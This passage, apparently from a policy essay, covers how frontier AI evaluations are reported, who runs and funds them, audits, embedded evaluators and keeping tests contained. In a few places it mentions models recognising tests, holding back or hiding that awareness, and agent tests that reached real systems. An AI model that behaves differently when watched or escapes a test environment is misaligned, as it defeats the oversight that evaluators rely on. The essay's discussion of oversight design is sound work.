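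These three reports predate STREAM, so they are weak evidence about how companies report now. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped create the standard they applied, and they chose companies that were already unusually open.

*Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, but its checks are simpler. The paper found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the descriptive information the paper checked for.

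For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The way the researchers collected the data could partly explain this gap. They relied on automatic converters, copied leaderboards and voluntary contributions, so a setting that a developer mentioned in a long PDF might never have reached the database.

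Readers could rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs each had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for chance, which probably explains some of these differences. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

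These audits can show that a result is hard to interpret or repeat, but not that it is wrong. A test may have been excellent even if the developer forgot to publish the sampling temperature. The audits also don't show whether a model is safe, since a developer may publish every setting it used to test a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety practices more directly. For its summer edition, the non-profit collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

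| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

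The experts graded every company at least as high on information sharing as on risk assessment. The two grades are not independent, however, because the institute says it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publish them. It also can't verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

The information sharing grade is also an imperfect measure of transparency. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), how it reports serious incidents, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that published every test result could still lose marks for declining to sign the statement. Readers can't calculate what a company would have scored without the endorsement indicator, because each expert chose how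 to weight the indicators and their individual grades are confidential.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Future of Life Institute lists among related work, is narrower and focuses on how open developers are about their models. A company could therefore improve its ranking by publishing its results, even alarming ones.

### What to withhold

If test designers published everything, anyone could check their tests, but some tests would become dangerous or useless. A question about how to make a virus more infectious, published with its correct answer, could help someone do it. Even harmless questions can contaminate a test once published, because models may be trained on them or on similar questions that developers generate from them.

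In its post on what evaluators should share, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous questions, details of successful attacks, and enough of the questions to protect the test from contamination. The department thinks protecting the test would require withholding a large share of the questions, but evaluators still disagree about how large.

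Evaluators can often replace a dangerous detail with a safer one. They can describe who wrote and checked the questions about weapons, and add some invented examples, instead of publishing the questions themselves. STREAM accepts a question with the pathogen and key steps blacked out, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. Publishing one such question does little to contaminate a test of several hundred.

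The Canadian post also recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For LabFix, the public would see the entry in the table, a government institute could read all 250 questions, and the developer would learn which kinds of answer were most dangerous.

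This arrangement has a drawback when the tester is independent. If the tester shows the developer every question on which a model gave dangerous help, the developer can train the next model to refuse those questions, and the tester can't sensibly reuse them. The tester could instead show the developer a random half of the failures and keep the rest for the next round. If the new model refused the questions the developer had seen but still answered the others, the developer would not have fixed the underlying weakness.

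Readers who can't see the sensitive details need some reason to believe the public summary. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous information without losing marks if it shares the information with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. This is better than relying on the developer alone, but a few experts will miss mistakes that a larger group of readers would find.

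The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have not agreed on how much evaluators should share. AISI notes that the tension between transparency and security is probably smaller for public benchmarks of harmless abilities, where a full description gives attackers nothing useful. The members agree that report templates help, but not on how flexible the templates should be, because evaluations vary so much.

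If every evaluator designs its own template, reports will remain hard to compare. But a rigid template could omit whatever matters most about a new kind of test, and the Canadian department worries that it would encourage companies to game the format. STREAM, the stricter of the two proposed formats, marks a report down for gaps, while *Every Eval Ever* accepts nearly any record.

A short required core with optional sections would probably work best. Every entry could give the model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions and attempts, the exact counts, and the tester's relationship to the developer. Red-teaming, uplift studies and explainability tests would each have an optional section.

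The template should also require a reason for every blank, such as "not measured", "not relevant" or "withheld, but checked by [named institute]". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could then have distinguished a company that never ran a test from one that kept the result secret, if someone outside the company had checked the reason.

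## Independence: who runs the tests and who checks them

When a developer withholds a result and reports that an outside institute checked it, readers need to know how independent the institute is. That depends on who pays for the test, who chooses what to test, who controls access to the model, and who may publish the findings. For example, a charity could pay for a test and write every question, but still have to delete a paragraph from its report because its contract gave the developer the final say on publication.

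### Four ways to run a test

In this rough scoring of four common arrangements, 0 means the developer decides, 2 means someone else does, and 1 means they share the decision or practice varies.

| Arrangement | Paying | Choosing the tests | Controlling access | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A contracted evaluator | 1: the developer often pays, but some evaluators refuse its money | 1: the evaluator chooses, within an agreed scope and time | 0 | 1: the evaluator publishes after the developer's review |
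| A government institute | 2: taxpayers pay | 2: the institute chooses | 0, unless a law requires access | 2: the institute or its government decides |
| An industry body, such as the planned SAFA | 1: developers share the cost | 1: developers choose together | 1: members agree on the rules | 1: members agree on the rules |

Adding up these scores would be a mistake, because a tester with its own funding and complete freedom to publish still can't test a model without access to it. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer can usually refuse that access.

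A government institute can be independent of developers without being open about its work. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret American framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. After the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly".

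Governments can also keep test questions secret so that they don't end up in models' training data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis.

Funding tests without compromising their independence is harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. An evaluator that criticised one company would then be less likely to lose its income. But the Forum represents the companies, so an evaluator that criticised all of them might still be at risk. The fund would protect evaluators better if people outside the industry decided who received the money.

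### What each level of access can support

Testers need much less access to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it isn't. One harmful answer from the public product proves a weakness, but a refusal may only mean that the safeguards blocked information the model could otherwise give.

| Access | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user, or an attacker with the same tools and time, can get from it | What the model could do without its safeguards |
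| The model without safeguards | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights | Whether the model behaves differently because it recognises the test |
| The model's reasoning and internal activity | Whether there are signs that the model recognised the test or held back | Whether the developer ran other tests and left out the bad results |
| Staff-level access to records, meetings and employees | Whether the company follows its own rules and reports its results fairly | What nobody at the company has tested or noticed |

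Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's chain of thought to detect evaluation awareness, but expects more capable models to be better at hiding that awareness.

Staff-level access doesn't automatically include everything above it in the table. An evaluator could attend every safety meeting but never receive a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. They could check whether the company followed its release procedure, but would struggle to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

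### What developers have allowed

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers, using company documents and survey answers about models from 2025. It found no information on outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Outside testing varied widely among the other five developers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Testers' right to publish |
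|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Not given | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | No filters or safety training | Between two and three weeks | Freely for tests of the released model, otherwise after review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Filters off | Between three and five weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
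| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | No filters or safety training | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | No filters or safety training | Not given | Freely after release |

xAI looks excellent on access, although it came seventh of nine in the institute's later safety index. Its details come from its own survey answers, and because it named no testers, outsiders can't ask them whether the answers are right. Z.ai gave its testers more freedom to publish than Anthropic did, but the academy answers to a Chinese ministry, which may have its own views on what to publish.

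Outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had begun using it widely within the company. Their results could still affect the public release, but came too late to prevent any harm from that internal use.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written its own minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities and helped write the standard, summarises it as five aims: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to choose and interpret the tests, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

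SecureBio asks developers for two versions of the model, the one they plan to release and one without safeguards. It never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see its public reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether anything it has removed affects the conclusions, which readers can't judge from a blacked-out paragraph.

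Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, but they can't force a developer to meet it. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 warns that evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio tested less than it would have liked and disclosed the shortfall. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but it helped readers see that they should put less weight on the result.

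A shared procedure could require developers to give evaluators a minimum number of days to test a model, or to delay the release if they gave fewer. Evaluators have little power to negotiate this one contract at a time, because a developer can look for another evaluator who will accept fewer days.

### Auditing the whole company

A test of one model can't reveal whether the company keeps its weights secure or lets managers overrule its safety staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would also cover these things. An auditor would get secure access to non-public information, verify the developer's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover risks including misuse, unintended model behaviour, information theft, and social harms such as addiction.

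The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
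- AAL-3 would take still less on trust, but isn't technically or organisationally feasible yet.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

These levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's safeguards are terrible, and that finding would deserve more confidence than a favourable one at AAL-1. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusions would be telling customers very little about its safety.

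Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer held. If an auditor found in March that a filter stopped nearly all requests for help with weapons, and the developer replaced the filter in April, that finding would lapse. A finding about how the board makes decisions could remain valid. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, automatically monitor things that change quickly, and do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

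Companies could still undermine this system by choosing lenient auditors. Suppose each auditor has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If a company secretly hired five and published only the most favourable report, there would be a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of at least one report missing the fault. Standard contracts could prevent this by requiring companies to disclose every audit they start.

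The paper recommends standard terms partly to stop companies from shopping for auditors. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model for this "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and some of these organisations would presumably gain work if audits became common. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but someone else should decide how much auditing is worth paying for.

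### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Anthropic committed to this, and on 18 September it announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Sam Altman has said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

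Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

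More than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for such evaluators on the same day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists them: no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and its payment should not depend on its findings.

Accenture seems to have trouble meeting the condition about other business, because it also works with Anthropic to promote companies' use of AI tools. NPR notes that neither company mentioned this potential conflict in its press release. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, Accenture might hesitate to publish a finding if it could lose both contracts as a result. Anthropic itself thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

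Anthropic is also talking to METR, which would use its own money. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it gets free computing and access to unreleased models, shares a building with some AI company staff, and has employees with close personal ties to people at those companies. In such a small field, experts with no ties at all would be hard to find. It matters more whether a tie gives the evaluator something to lose by publishing bad news, as METR's access to unreleased models clearly does.

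Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a related objection. Suppose an evaluator sits with the safety team for six months and reports that a new safeguard works well. The report contains evidence about the safeguard if the evaluator chose the attacks, recorded the results and let another expert check the records, but not if the evaluator simply believed what colleagues said.

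This objection is right, but evaluators still need access to internal results to discover whether a company left some out. The objection is a reason to judge embedded evaluators by what they produce. They could publish which records they requested but didn't get, which tests they chose themselves, and where they disagreed with the company. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

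### Audit laws and certificates

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate". The EU's stricter code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless their model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

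NPR reported in September that no law required outside evaluation, though Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit doesn't necessarily test a model, so, like the outside auditing in the White House accord, these audits may not make developers' results comparable.

The original 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state, which would help officials identify bad ones. The original version of SB 813, another California bill, would allow state-approved private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence could be worth a lot of money, so it would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to prefer whichever body was easiest to satisfy.

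Certificates can also cover something other than what a buyer expects. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched on 14 October 2026. One tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and document summarisers. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language, and it includes the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards.

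Suppose a hospital builds an appointment chatbot on a frontier model, and the chatbot does well in BSI's tests. Patients then have some reason to trust its answers about appointments. But the result is almost no evidence of whether the underlying model could help with a cyber attack, because nobody needed to test that.

Of BSI's other two schemes, one covers high-risk biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, and the other covers how a company manages a product's risks. The biometric scheme can't yet provide the certification that EU law requires, because BSI is still waiting for official approval. Biometric Update warns that readiness checks, technical tests and voluntary certificates are not substitutes for legally required assessments.

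The Appia Foundation's planned specifications could make certificates easier to compare by giving assessors the same criteria. Each certificate would still have to state the exact product and version, and whether the assessor tested it or only read the documents.

### Keeping dangerous tests contained

Outside testers also need to avoid causing the harm they are trying to measure. In 2026, misconfigured test environments allowed several evaluations to reach real systems. By October, 400 scientists from 34 countries had signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced models, according to a Russian news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The signatories want developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests and independent experts to oversee those tests. They also want a register of serious cyber incidents,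 which would eventually become public.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign, called the incidents engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, a containment procedure can prevent engineering failures. Small risks also add up over many runs. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of reaching a real system, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 runs will do so.

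A shared procedure for testing agents would need at least these rules:

- Testers block all outside connections by default and give a written reason for any exception.
- Someone outside the test team checks the environment before the first run and after every change.
- The environment contains no real passwords, customer data or payment details.
- Testers try out the emergency stop in advance. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the automatic shutdown failed.
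- The logs are in a place that the model can't alter.
- A named person has the authority to stop the test and the duty to warn anyone it affects.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, although testers can imitate outside services, as OpenAI did for its coding agents. For the most dangerous capabilities, it is reasonable to accept somewhat less realistic results to avoid attacking a real company.

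Incident reports should record the model version, what it accessed, how long the incident lasted, when the testers noticed, and when they told the owner of the affected system. They should also state whether the incident affected a published score. A White House task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A shared procedure should require the same of outside evaluators, because they can make the same mistakes.

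### Whether countries could accept each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests, which could save a lot of work. Ten institutes that each assessed the same 24 models a year would carry out 240 assessments, but if they trusted each other completely, they could divide just 24 among themselves.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out only the aim of measuring advanced AI in internationally recognised ways. The network's members don't appear to have agreed to accept each other's results.

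A dispute between Britain and the United States shows why governments might hesitate to rely on each other's tests. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities judged them secure. The request led Anthropic to stop AISI from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. While AISI lacked access, Britain would have had to rely on American tests under a mostly secret framework.

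Washington reversed the policy in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of testing the latest models but wouldn't guarantee permanent access. If Britain had given up its own testing in exchange for recognition, it would have had little to rely on when another government withheld its evidence.

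Results also go out of date. As Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A product can also have different filters in two countries, and its safeguards may work better in English than in Korean. South Korea could sensibly accept a British measurement of a model's chemistry knowledge, but it should test the Korean product's refusals itself.

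Repeated tests also catch mistakes. If two institutes each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is only a 4% chance that both miss it. The benefit is smaller if they use the same questions and harness, because they will tend to miss the same things. The second institute should therefore change part of the method rather than just rerun the first institute's code.

Recognition could probably replace most repeated capability tests if the institutes examined the same version, shared their full records and set an expiry date. Each country would still apply its own threshold to the score. The institutes could also repeat a random sample of assessments. Repeating four of the 24 would bring the total to 28, far below 240. If 30% of the original assessments contained serious errors, and a repeat always revealed them, four checks would have about a three in four chance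 of finding one. The chance would be much lower if only one assessment were bad, so the institutes should always repeat the test when a wrong answer could contribute to mass casualties.
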